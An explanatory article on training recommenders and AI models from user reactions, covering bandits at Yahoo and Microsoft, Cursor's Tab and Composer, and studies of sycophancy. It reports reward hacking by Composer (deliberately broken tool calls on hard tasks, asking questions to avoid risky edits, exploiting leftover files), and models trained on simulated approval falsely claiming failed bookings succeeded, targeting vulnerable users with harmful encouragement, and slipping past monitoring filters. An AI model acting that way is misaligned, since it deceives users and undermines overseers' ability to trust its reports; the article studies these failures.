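They imagined that Yahoo would try out articles on a small share of its traffic and show the rest of its visitors whichever article currently looked best. The table gives the click rate in each part of the traffic, where 1 is the rate for random articles. "Sharing" means that the algorithm also applied what it learned about one article to similar ones.

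| Algorithm | Main traffic | Exploring traffic | Main traffic, with 1% of the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε-greedy, ignoring who the user is | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| ε-greedy, personalised | 1.77 | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| LinUCB, personalised | 1.80 | 1.65 | 1.38 |
| ε-greedy, personalised with sharing | 1.74 | 1.52 | 1.34 |
| LinUCB, personalised with sharing | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

The paper's main result is that LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than ε-greedy, but this compares the third row with the first. Personalisation accounts for most of that gain, since LinUCB beat personalised ε-greedy by only 1.5%. Smarter exploration mattered more in the exploring traffic, where users clicked 26% more often with LinUCB than with personalised ε-greedy, so the experiment worsened their recommendations less. It also mattered more when the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, where LinUCB with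 sharing led by about 10%. A team with few options and a lot of traffic can therefore start with ε-greedy, while one with thousands of new items a day has more to gain from LinUCB.

The table also shows that collecting a random log reduces clicks. People who saw random articles clicked about 44% less than people in LinUCB's main traffic.

#### Running a bandit live

Microsoft later ran contextual bandits on live traffic. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) reports 25% to 30% more clicks on two websites, including the news portal MSN, and 18% more revenue on a third. (Elsewhere the paper puts the gains at 14% to 25%.) The content recommendation systems that the bandits were compared with didn't explore.

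Much of the work was in recording the data correctly. MSN's editors sometimes locked a breaking story in place, and a typical log would then record the editors' choice as if the algorithm had made it. The service instead logged each of the algorithm's choices when it was made, along with the probability of that choice. With these probabilities, a team can use inverse propensity weighting to estimate how other policies would have performed on the same traffic.

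Fast reactions can also mislead a system that learns continuously. If people click a clickbait headline within seconds but take several minutes to choose a serious article, the clickbait looks better until the other clicks arrive. The Microsoft service therefore held all data back for the same length of time before learning from it. It also had to keep adapting, because breaking news could suddenly change what readers wanted. Many learning algorithms make ever smaller adjustments as data accumulates, so for MSN the team reset their size every day.

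### Policy gradients and Cursor Tab

A bandit like LinUCB chooses from a list and keeps statistics on each item. This doesn't work for a model that writes code, because almost every suggestion is new. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the model's own probabilities. The model behaves somewhat randomly, each action earns a reward R, and training changes the model's weights in proportion to

average of R × ∇ log π(action)

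where π(action) is the probability that the model gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(action) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

In 2025, Cursor used this method to train Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it for the programmer to accept with the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. The model often has too little information to know what the programmer will do next, and wrong suggestions are distracting, so it also has to learn when to show nothing.

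Their simplified version of the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes a suggestion only above that threshold. More generally, if an accepted suggestion earns a and a rejected one costs b, making a suggestion pays when

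a × p − b × (1 − p) > 0

(a + b) × p > b

p > b / (a + b)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of a to b, so rewards of 3 and −1 also give 25%, and equal values of a and b give 50%. For a threshold of 15%, which Jackson and colleagues say GitHub's Copilot once used in a separate filter, a could be 0.85 and b 0.15. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model then suggests edits elsewhere in the code.

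The model never has to calculate p. Suppose it makes suggestions for 50 of 100 similar requests. If programmers accept 20 of the 50, the rewards add up to 15 − 7.5 = 7.5, and training makes such suggestions more likely. If they accept only five, the total is 3.75 − 11.25 = −7.5, and training makes them less likely.

Like a bandit algorithm, this method needs exploration. If training pushes the probability of a certain kind of suggestion close to zero, programmers stop seeing it. The system then collects no feedback on that kind of suggestion, even if programmers would welcome the model's newer ones.

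#### What the results leave unmeasured

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions to programmers than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

Showing 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate leaves the number of accepted suggestions almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), whatever the starting rate, so programmers mainly gained fewer interruptions. But the new model probably did more than hide bad suggestions. Hiding 21% of suggestions without losing any that programmers would have accepted would raise the acceptance rate by 27% (1 ÷ 0.79), slightly less than the 28% increase, and no real filter is that accurate.

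Cursor's announcement doesn't report whether accepted suggestions got longer or shorter, how much of the code programmers kept, or how often they got no suggestion when they would have wanted one. A team can't measure the last of these from its logs, because programmers can't accept a suggestion they never see. It could estimate the frequency by showing a small random sample of the suggestions its model would have withheld.

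The definition of a rejection also matters. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source version of Cursor's method, which records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit first. If a programmer takes 11 seconds to read a long suggestion, the system therefore records a rejection. The project couldn't use GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt, because a programmer sees only one suggestion per request.

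RLinf had too few real users for a test, so another language model scored the code suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 scored by a model over 20 times its size. This result shows that the software works, but not whether programmers would accept more of the model's code.

### Why the data has to be fresh

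The policy-gradient formula is correct only for actions chosen by the model being trained. After one update, the logged replies come from the previous model. In principle, a team can correct for this by weighting each logged reply by how much more or less likely the new model is to produce it than the old one. But small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long reply. If an update makes each token in a 200-token reply 2% more likely, the whole reply becomes over 50 times as likely, and a few examples with such large weights can dominate the training.

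Old data can also push a model too far. Suppose users complain that a coding agent writes too many comments, and the first update reduces the number of comments. If the team keeps training on the same complaints, the number keeps falling past the right level, because the data contains no reactions to the new behaviour.

Cursor therefore releases a new version of Tab, collects reactions to it and uses them for the next update. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues described it.

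Nie and colleagues at Meta measured the benefit of fresh data by training two copies of the same chatbot, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, people used the first copy's characters 10.6% more intensively, and the team's measure of how widely people used them was 1.6% higher.

Reward models also go out of date. One of Meta's, trained on data up to September 2024, agreed with annotators in 72.5% of comparisons from the September batch but only 57.2% from the October batch. Retraining with the October data raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1% and barely changed accuracy on the older batch, so the team could keep adding new data without losing what the model had already learned.

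### Composer's five-hour loop

In 2026, Cursor extended the approach from single suggestions to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that it's fairly easy to simulate a computer but much harder to simulate the person giving instructions, so they also train on real use. Each round has five steps:

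1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Turn users' reactions into rewards.
3. Update the model's weights.
4. Run the new version on a set of coding tests to check that it hasn't become worse at something.
5. Release it if the results are good.

A round takes about five hours, so most of the data comes from the version in training or one very close to it. The company A/B tested the results on Composer 1.5 among people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

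| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These improvements are plausible, but the announcement gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The three measures may also be connected, because people who wait less may complain less about the same code. If Cursor uses similar measures in the reward, the first two results mainly show that training increased what it was meant to increase.

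The team needs large batches of data partly because the effects it is measuring are small. Suppose 10% of conversations with the old version led to a dissatisfied follow-up. If the 3.13% is a relative change, the new rate is about 9.7%. A difference that small takes about 73,000 conversations with each version to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A single five-hour update probably changes the rate by much less, so its effect is even harder to distinguish from noise. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations, so halving it takes four times as many.

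### Two reward hacks

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. The first was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Tool calls are the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid one, presumably because such examples looked like technical errors.

The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. Suppose success has a reward of 1 and failure a reward of −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a hard task. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A discarded example has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. Training therefore makes honest attempts less likely. Other actions, including broken calls, become more likely because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1.

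If c is the reward for avoiding the task, an attempt pays only when

p > (b + c) / (a + b)

If a and b are both 1 and c is 0, the model should avoid every task on which its chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If c is −1, the threshold falls to 0%, and an honest attempt is always at least as good as a broken call.

The second hack was harder to recognise because the behaviour can be useful. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues say the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, which they don't describe. Without a correction, the share of replies with edits would have fallen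 steeply. Cursor noticed the problem in its monitoring and changed the reward.

An ordinary quality measure can improve while this happens. Suppose users keep 90% of the agent's edits on 80 easy tasks and 40% on 20 risky ones.

| | Attempts all 100 tasks | Asks questions on the risky ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edits made | 100 | 80 |
| Edits kept | 80 | 72 |
| Share of edits kept | 80% | 90% |

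The share of edits kept rises by 10 percentage points, yet users end up with eight fewer useful edits.

Meta had the opposite problem with clarifying questions. Nie and colleagues found that users seldom give a question a thumbs-up and save it for the final answer, so the model that predicted thumbs-up preferred long answers over clarifying questions. Both companies' systems scored questions that users hadn't really judged. Meta's system scored no thumbs-up as the worst possible result, while Cursor's scored no edit above a bad edit.

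Cases that a team drops or leaves unscored also affect what the system is rewarded for. Before training, the team should list every way an interaction can end and decide what reward each should get.

| How the interaction ends | Easy way to handle it | What the model may learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model shows no suggestion | Reward of 0 | To stay silent when acceptance is unlikely, as Cursor intended |
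| A tool call is invalid | Drop the example | To break tool calls on hard tasks |
| The model asks a question | Score only edits | To ask instead of making risky edits |
| The user leaves without reacting | Drop the example | Nothing that discourages replies that drive people away |

The team can then check which ending has the highest reward on a task that the model will probably fail. It should also track how often each ending occurs in every new version. A rise in discarded examples could come from a technical fault or from a reward hack.

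### Do real users make hacks easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores data. But they argue that hacking is "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that exploits the scoring gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't work, so each attempted hack alerts the company to a flaw.

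The argument depends on users noticing the fault and on their reaction affecting the reward. They will probably notice if a feature doesn't work or the agent asks ten questions in a row. They are less likely to notice a security hole, a missing test or code that will be hard to change next year. Suppose that in every 100 edits, a shortcut increases the number that work the first time by two but adds a security hole to five, and users notice one hole in 50. Training will encourage the shortcut because it produces two extra successes and, on average, only 0.1 complaints.

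Cursor's examples give the argument limited support. The company credits monitoring, not user complaints, with revealing the clarifying questions, and it doesn't say how it discovered the broken tool calls. Monitoring also works without users. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes training a later model, also called Composer 2.5, on many simulated tasks, some of which required it to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a piece of software to reconstruct it. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* reports that the company found these shortcuts with monitoring tools.

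Unlike a simulation, real users provide evidence about faults the designers didn't think to test for. But users can't see every fault, so a team still needs to choose some checks of its own without waiting for complaints.

### How often to update

Companies that train on user reactions update their systems at very different speeds.

| System | Time between versions | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
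| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | The model's weights |
| Cursor Composer | About 5 hours | The model's weights |
| SAGE | About 2 days | The instructions given to the model |
| Meta's AI characters | About a month | The model's weights and the reward models |

*SAGE* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a model's instructions without changing the model itself. An AI agent looks for patterns of failure in recent conversations and proposes new versions of the instructions. Up to three versions that pass a clinical review go into an A/B test against the current one, and the best becomes the new default. Writing the new versions takes about an hour and costs $66 on average. The test takes about 48 hours because it measures how many users come back the next day, so a faster agent would barely speed up the process.

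Composer's loop can run every five hours because most tasks are short and users react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents take on longer jobs and users return only every few hours. Users will then react less often, but each reaction will concern a finished piece of work, so it should be easier to interpret.

Frequent updates keep the data fresh but make problems that develop slowly harder to trace. At one version every five hours, a fault that takes 30 days to appear will have passed through about 144 versions. A short collection period may also give an unrepresentative sample. Five hours of data from the European morning, for example, will include little from American programmers. A team can reduce both problems by keeping some users on an older version for several weeks and by mixing data from different times of day, although some of that data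 will be slightly older.

The size of each update also matters. Nie and colleagues released eight versions of Meta's characters between August 2024 and April 2025, and all but version 12 did better than the version they replaced. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal test prompts, a second reward model scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, the breadth of use barely changed and the intensity of use fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the update had exploited errors in the reward model. It now aims for a new version's replies to score higher about 60% of the time and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

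After this failure, the team also decided to use predicted user reactions only for rejection sampling, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Cursor does train directly on reactions, perhaps because whether code stays in a project is better evidence than whether someone keeps chatting.

Other companies keep users out of the training loop until late in the process. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. It tests them on fixed cases, has GitHub and Microsoft engineers use them, and gives only the most promising to a small share of customers. This makes the data less fresh, but gives people time to look at each version before most users get it.

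## How optimising for approval changes a system and its users

Composer's broken tool calls exploited the way Cursor counted its data. A system can also raise its reward through the people who provide it, in three ways. Users may approve of something that does them no good, as when an assistant praises the crash diet they have already decided on. They may approve because they can't see a failure, as when the assistant says it has ordered the ingredients but the order didn't go through. Or the system may change what users see or want, as when a month of creamy recipes leads them to click on creamy recipes.

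These problems need different data to detect. Users might rate the diet advice lower if asked a month later, but they can't discover that the order failed by reflection alone. Clicks on the creamy recipes can be sincere and well informed even when the system partly caused them.

### Do people rate flattery higher?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. They first found that sycophancy is common. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. Even when members of a Reddit forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

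The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

| Effect of endorsement, compared with criticism | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Own conflict |
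| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same source again. Many described the sycophantic models as fair or objective, so asking users whether a reply was objective may not reveal sycophancy. Switching the tone from warm to machine-like did not significantly change the effect on people's judgement, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI.

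None of these experiments included a neutral reply for comparison, partly because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody had independently judged who was right, so the difference of about one point on a seven-point scale could mean that flattery made people too sure of themselves, that criticism made them doubt themselves, or both. The quality ratings are ambiguous in the same way, since people may dislike criticism more than they like flattery.

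In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support but not significantly higher for practical information.

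More flattery doesn't always bring more approval, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, which put accuracy first, asked for mild sycophancy, asked for strong sycophancy, or left its default behaviour alone. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%.

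Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the default. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the default, perhaps because the default was already quite sycophantic. This suggests that training on ratings may not make an ordinary assistant much more sycophantic, but it could stop the assistant from becoming more accurate.

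With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from extra flattery. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. The accuracy scores come from a separate test, so they don't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer. In a second experiment, 198 people each revised emails with one of the versions, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

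### Ratings of real conversations

People in experiments have little at stake, so it's useful to know how users rate real conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* looks for "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude, meaning the potential to leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. For example, a user might ask the assistant to write every message to a romantic interest and send them unchanged. Even the most common severe type, which risks distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations the researchers analysed.

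The researchers also classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three types. When there were signs that harm had actually happened, the results depended on the harm:

- Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average.
- Users who seemed to have acted against their values gave far fewer. Many had sent a message the assistant wrote and come back to say they regretted it.

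A rating can therefore capture harm if the user discovers the harm before giving the rating. This contrast partly results from the method, because the researchers often recognised that someone had acted against their values by the regret the person expressed. People who hold a false belief usually don't know it is false.

We can't tell from the study how the same users would have rated a different reply. People looking for validation may simply rate more generously, although the pattern was similar across topics.

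Anthropic's researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used the reward model to pick the best reply to each prompt. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as replies picked without it. Judging replies on more than user approval seems to have removed most of the incentive for disempowering replies that raw ratings would create, but it didn't create an incentive to avoid them.

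### Training on simulated approval

None of these studies trained a model on the approval they measured. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did so with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that its developers had already trained to avoid harmful replies, and repeated these steps until the reward stopped rising:

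1. The current model talks to simulated users.
2. A second language model, playing the user, rates each conversation.
3. The best-rated conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down.
4. The model trains on both with KTO, the method for single yes/no ratings.

The researchers did this in four settings.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
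| A user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft | Support for doing it | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
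| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because the method can only reinforce replies the model already produces by chance, and in most of the settings the original model almost never behaved this way.

#### Failures that users can't see

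In the booking setting, unlike in the others, the user doesn't want anything unwise. They rate the conversation badly if they hear about an error, and they can't see the failed tool call. Suppose 80% of users give a thumbs-up when told they have a ticket, and 10% do when told the booking failed. A false claim of success then gets eight times as many thumbs-ups as an honest report of failure. The user may not find out until they get to the airport, long after rating the conversation.

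More ratings or more careful users wouldn't help here, but the operator has a record of the failed call. It can automatically compare what the assistant told the user with what the tool returned, and treat a false claim as a failure whatever the rating. This works only for claims the operator can check against its own records, so it wouldn't catch a wrong oven temperature, for example.

#### Targeting a small minority

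At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic because many people discussing their personal problems would appreciate responsible advice. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the first setting with two groups of users. One group rewarded encouragement, and the background information the model received about them implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other rewarded good advice, and their background suggested that they made their own decisions.

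Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. According to the researchers, the exact clue doesn't matter, and the result also held when the background didn't describe these users as gullible.

A numerical example shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users want encouragement and all users give a thumbs-up when they get the kind of reply they prefer.

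| What the model does | Thumbs-up |
| --- | --- |
| Encourages everyone | 20 |
| Gives everyone responsible advice | 980 |
| Gives each user what they prefer | 1,000 |

To the team, the change from the second row to the third looks like a small improvement in satisfaction, from 98% to 100%. Someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none that involve a targeted user.

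Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users rewarded harm, there was no difference. Those tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. To detect it, a team would need to test the model on conversations like those in its training data, including ones with vulnerable users.

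Reading the model's reasoning did not help much more. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user.

#### Why safety data and filters only partly helped

The researchers first tried adding public datasets that teach models to prefer harmless replies. In the first setting, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when these datasets made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so a team relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem. One explanation is that the added examples taught the model how to behave in general, while the ratings kept rewarding it for encouraging particular users.

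They then had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and keep harmful ones from counting as good examples. They tried several versions of this filter. One scored harm from 1 to 5 and discarded conversations that scored above 2, and another used the harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting, and filtering failed in two ways.

In the settings about temptation and politics, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became consistently harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed. If users prefer the most encouraging reply that the filter allows, each round of training moves the model toward such replies, and nothing prevents it from going past the filter's limit when it talks to users.

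In the other two settings, the filter missed less obvious harm. It stopped the booking assistant from claiming false successes, but the assistant then learned to discourage people from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. A customer could eventually discover that a booking was false, but might never realise that the assistant had talked them out of a trip because its tool was broken.

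### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

One objection is that the researchers instructed the simulated users to want affirmation, so the experiments show that training produces whatever behaviour is rated highly, but not that real people would rate this behaviour highly. Williams and colleagues accept that some of the ratings are unrealistic, especially where users enjoy the harmful action and then rate the chatbot more highly. They reply that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give such ratings. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions.

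The objection is weakest for the booking assistant, because anyone might give a thumbs-up after hearing that they have a ticket. It is stronger for the claim about vulnerable users. In experiments, real people rate flattering replies higher, which supports the direction of the effect, but nobody has measured how many would reward encouragement to take drugs. A real model would also have to recognise these users from ordinary conversation instead of a written description.

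Real ratings have caused a milder version of the problem at Meta. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give thumbs-up, like hearts, at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model that predicted thumbs-up learned to favour flattery. The model also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier and too little to the quality of the latest reply.

#### Later experiments

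Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated the three settings other than the booking assistant with 11 models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others, and correlated this difference with model size. A correlation of 1 would mean that the difference always grew with model size, and −1 that it always shrank.

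| Setting | Correlation between size and targeted harm |
| --- | --- |
| Temptation | −0.84 |
| Trying something harmful | +0.81 |
| Politics | +0.72 |

Further tests linked this reversal to the design of the settings. In the first setting, the model played a therapist, and its instructions openly described the user's weaknesses. In the other two, it was a general assistant and had to infer what users wanted to hear from their writing style. Larger models are probably better at picking up such hints, so a team can't assume that a more capable model will be safer to train on ratings.

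The training method also mattered. Williams and colleagues compared conversations from many different prompts and trained on those with the highest and lowest ratings, so a rare harmful reply could have a large influence if it was rated very highly. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO to compare five replies to the same prompt, so a model that seldom produced a harmful reply had little chance to learn from one. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that this gives some protection, but that a team loses it by training on replies from another source.

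These 11 models date from about 2023 and 2024, so none is newer than the model in the original experiments. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a more recent model, Qwen3-8B, along with Llama-3.1-8B, on different tasks. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Audiences of 20 simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and the models trained on the winners and on the audience's comments. The table gives the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged as misleading or false.

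| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, though most texts remained accurate. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts.

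El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the one from the trained model in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so simulated approval predicted human approval to some extent. But misleading pitches had become only 0.3 percentage points more common, so people must mostly have preferred the trained model's pitches for reasons other than misleading content.

### How a chance lead becomes permanent

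Even when users judge well and can see everything relevant, a system that shows only its current favourite can get stuck on a worse option, as in the earlier examples. It can also make one option look clearly more popular when users like both equally. Suppose the recipe assistant's home page has two equally good recipes, A and B, and 10% of the people who see either one click on it. On the first day, the assistant shows each recipe 100 times, and A gets 12 clicks while B gets nine. A gap of at least three clicks would occur by chance more than half the time, but from the second day the assistant shows only A, 200 times a day.

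| | A: times shown | A: clicks | A: click rate | B: times shown | B: clicks | B: click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After day 1 | 100 | 12 | 12.0% | 100 | 9 | 9.0% |
| After day 2 | 300 | 32 | 10.7% | 100 | 9 | 9.0% |
| After day 30 | 5,900 | 592 | 10.0% | 100 | 9 | 9.0% |

A's estimated click rate falls to its true value, while B's stays slightly too low unless the assistant explores. By the end of the month, A has 66 times as many clicks as B, and anyone who looks only at the totals will think users clearly chose A.

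If all users have the same tastes, they lose nothing by seeing only recipe A, although whoever wrote recipe B loses views. But suppose half of them click on A 15% of the time and on B 5% of the time, and the other half do the reverse. Both recipes still average 10%. Showing everyone A gets 10 clicks per 100 views, while showing each group its favourite would get 15. The log makes the two groups look more alike than they are, because everyone's history consists of recipe A. A personalised system trained on this log would have little information about who prefers B.

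Homogenisation occurs when different people end up seeing the same things. Personalisation can cause a different problem, narrowing, where each person sees a smaller range of things even as people's feeds become less alike. For example, someone who likes both creamy pasta and curry might see only creamy pasta.

A user's narrow history doesn't prove that the algorithm caused it. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached politically extreme channels through their own subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected that the site's recommendations were leading them there. To measure an algorithm's effect, researchers need to know what the same people would have seen without it.

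### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of the tweets, mixed together in random order.

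The differences below are in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers normally vary. A positive number means the algorithm's selection contained more of what was measured than the chronological selection did.

| Measure | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| The tweet expresses anger | +0.47 |
| The political tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| The political tweet is hostile to the other side | +0.24 |
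| The reader feels better about their own side | +0.08 |
| The reader feels better about the other side | −0.17 |
| The reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| The reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments showed that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. Yet they liked the algorithm's choices only slightly more overall, and they liked its political choices less. The algorithm didn't always show people what they would have asked for, because it was designed to predict reactions such as replies and retweets, and people often react to things they would rather not see.

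The researchers then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, using each participant's ten favourites from the roughly 20 tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. It achieved this mostly by removing tweets from the other political side, and it reduced hostility towards the reader's own side but not towards the other. Ranking by stated preferences can therefore narrow the range of political views people see. When a reader rated several tweets equally, choosing the less hostile ones greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without making the feed more one-sided.

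The pool of only 20 tweets may have contained few polite ones from the other side, and a real platform could find more. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm has some influence even on the chronological feed, because people follow accounts that it has shown them and writers learn what it rewards. This could make the measured differences too small.

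### Do people's preferences change for good?

The audit measured how people felt immediately after reading a tweet. It is harder to tell whether a system changes what they want in the long run. Suppose clicks on recipe A rise from 10% to 13% over several months. People may have acquired a taste for it, or those who disliked it may have stopped using the assistant. A team could test which happened by giving random groups of users different recommendations for a month, then giving everyone the same choice and counting those who left as well as those who stayed.

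The best-known experiments on social media found little lasting change. In one, Guess and colleagues (2023, cited by Milli and colleagues) changed the ranking of some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during an election campaign. Between two weeks and three months later, they found no significant effect on how people felt about the two political sides. But changing a few users' feeds doesn't change what everyone else posts. If ranking makes politicians and publishers angrier, both groups in the experiment see the result, so comparing the groups won't reveal it.

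Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring its advice over advice from friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51, against 5.70 in the neutral group).

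These differences were small, and other measures hardly changed. People in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as people in the neutral group, felt about as understood by other people, and were just as willing to accept that they might be wrong. Their preference for the chatbot's advice appeared early and then stayed about the same, while their feeling that the chatbot understood them kept growing. The study ended when people stopped using the chatbots, so it doesn't show whether the effects lasted.

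A chatbot's sycophancy may have even less effect on opinions in a single conversation. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people changed their rating of a policy after about 37% of discussions, and this hardly depended on how sycophantic the chatbot was. Their confidence depended on it more, falling after 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% of those with the default.

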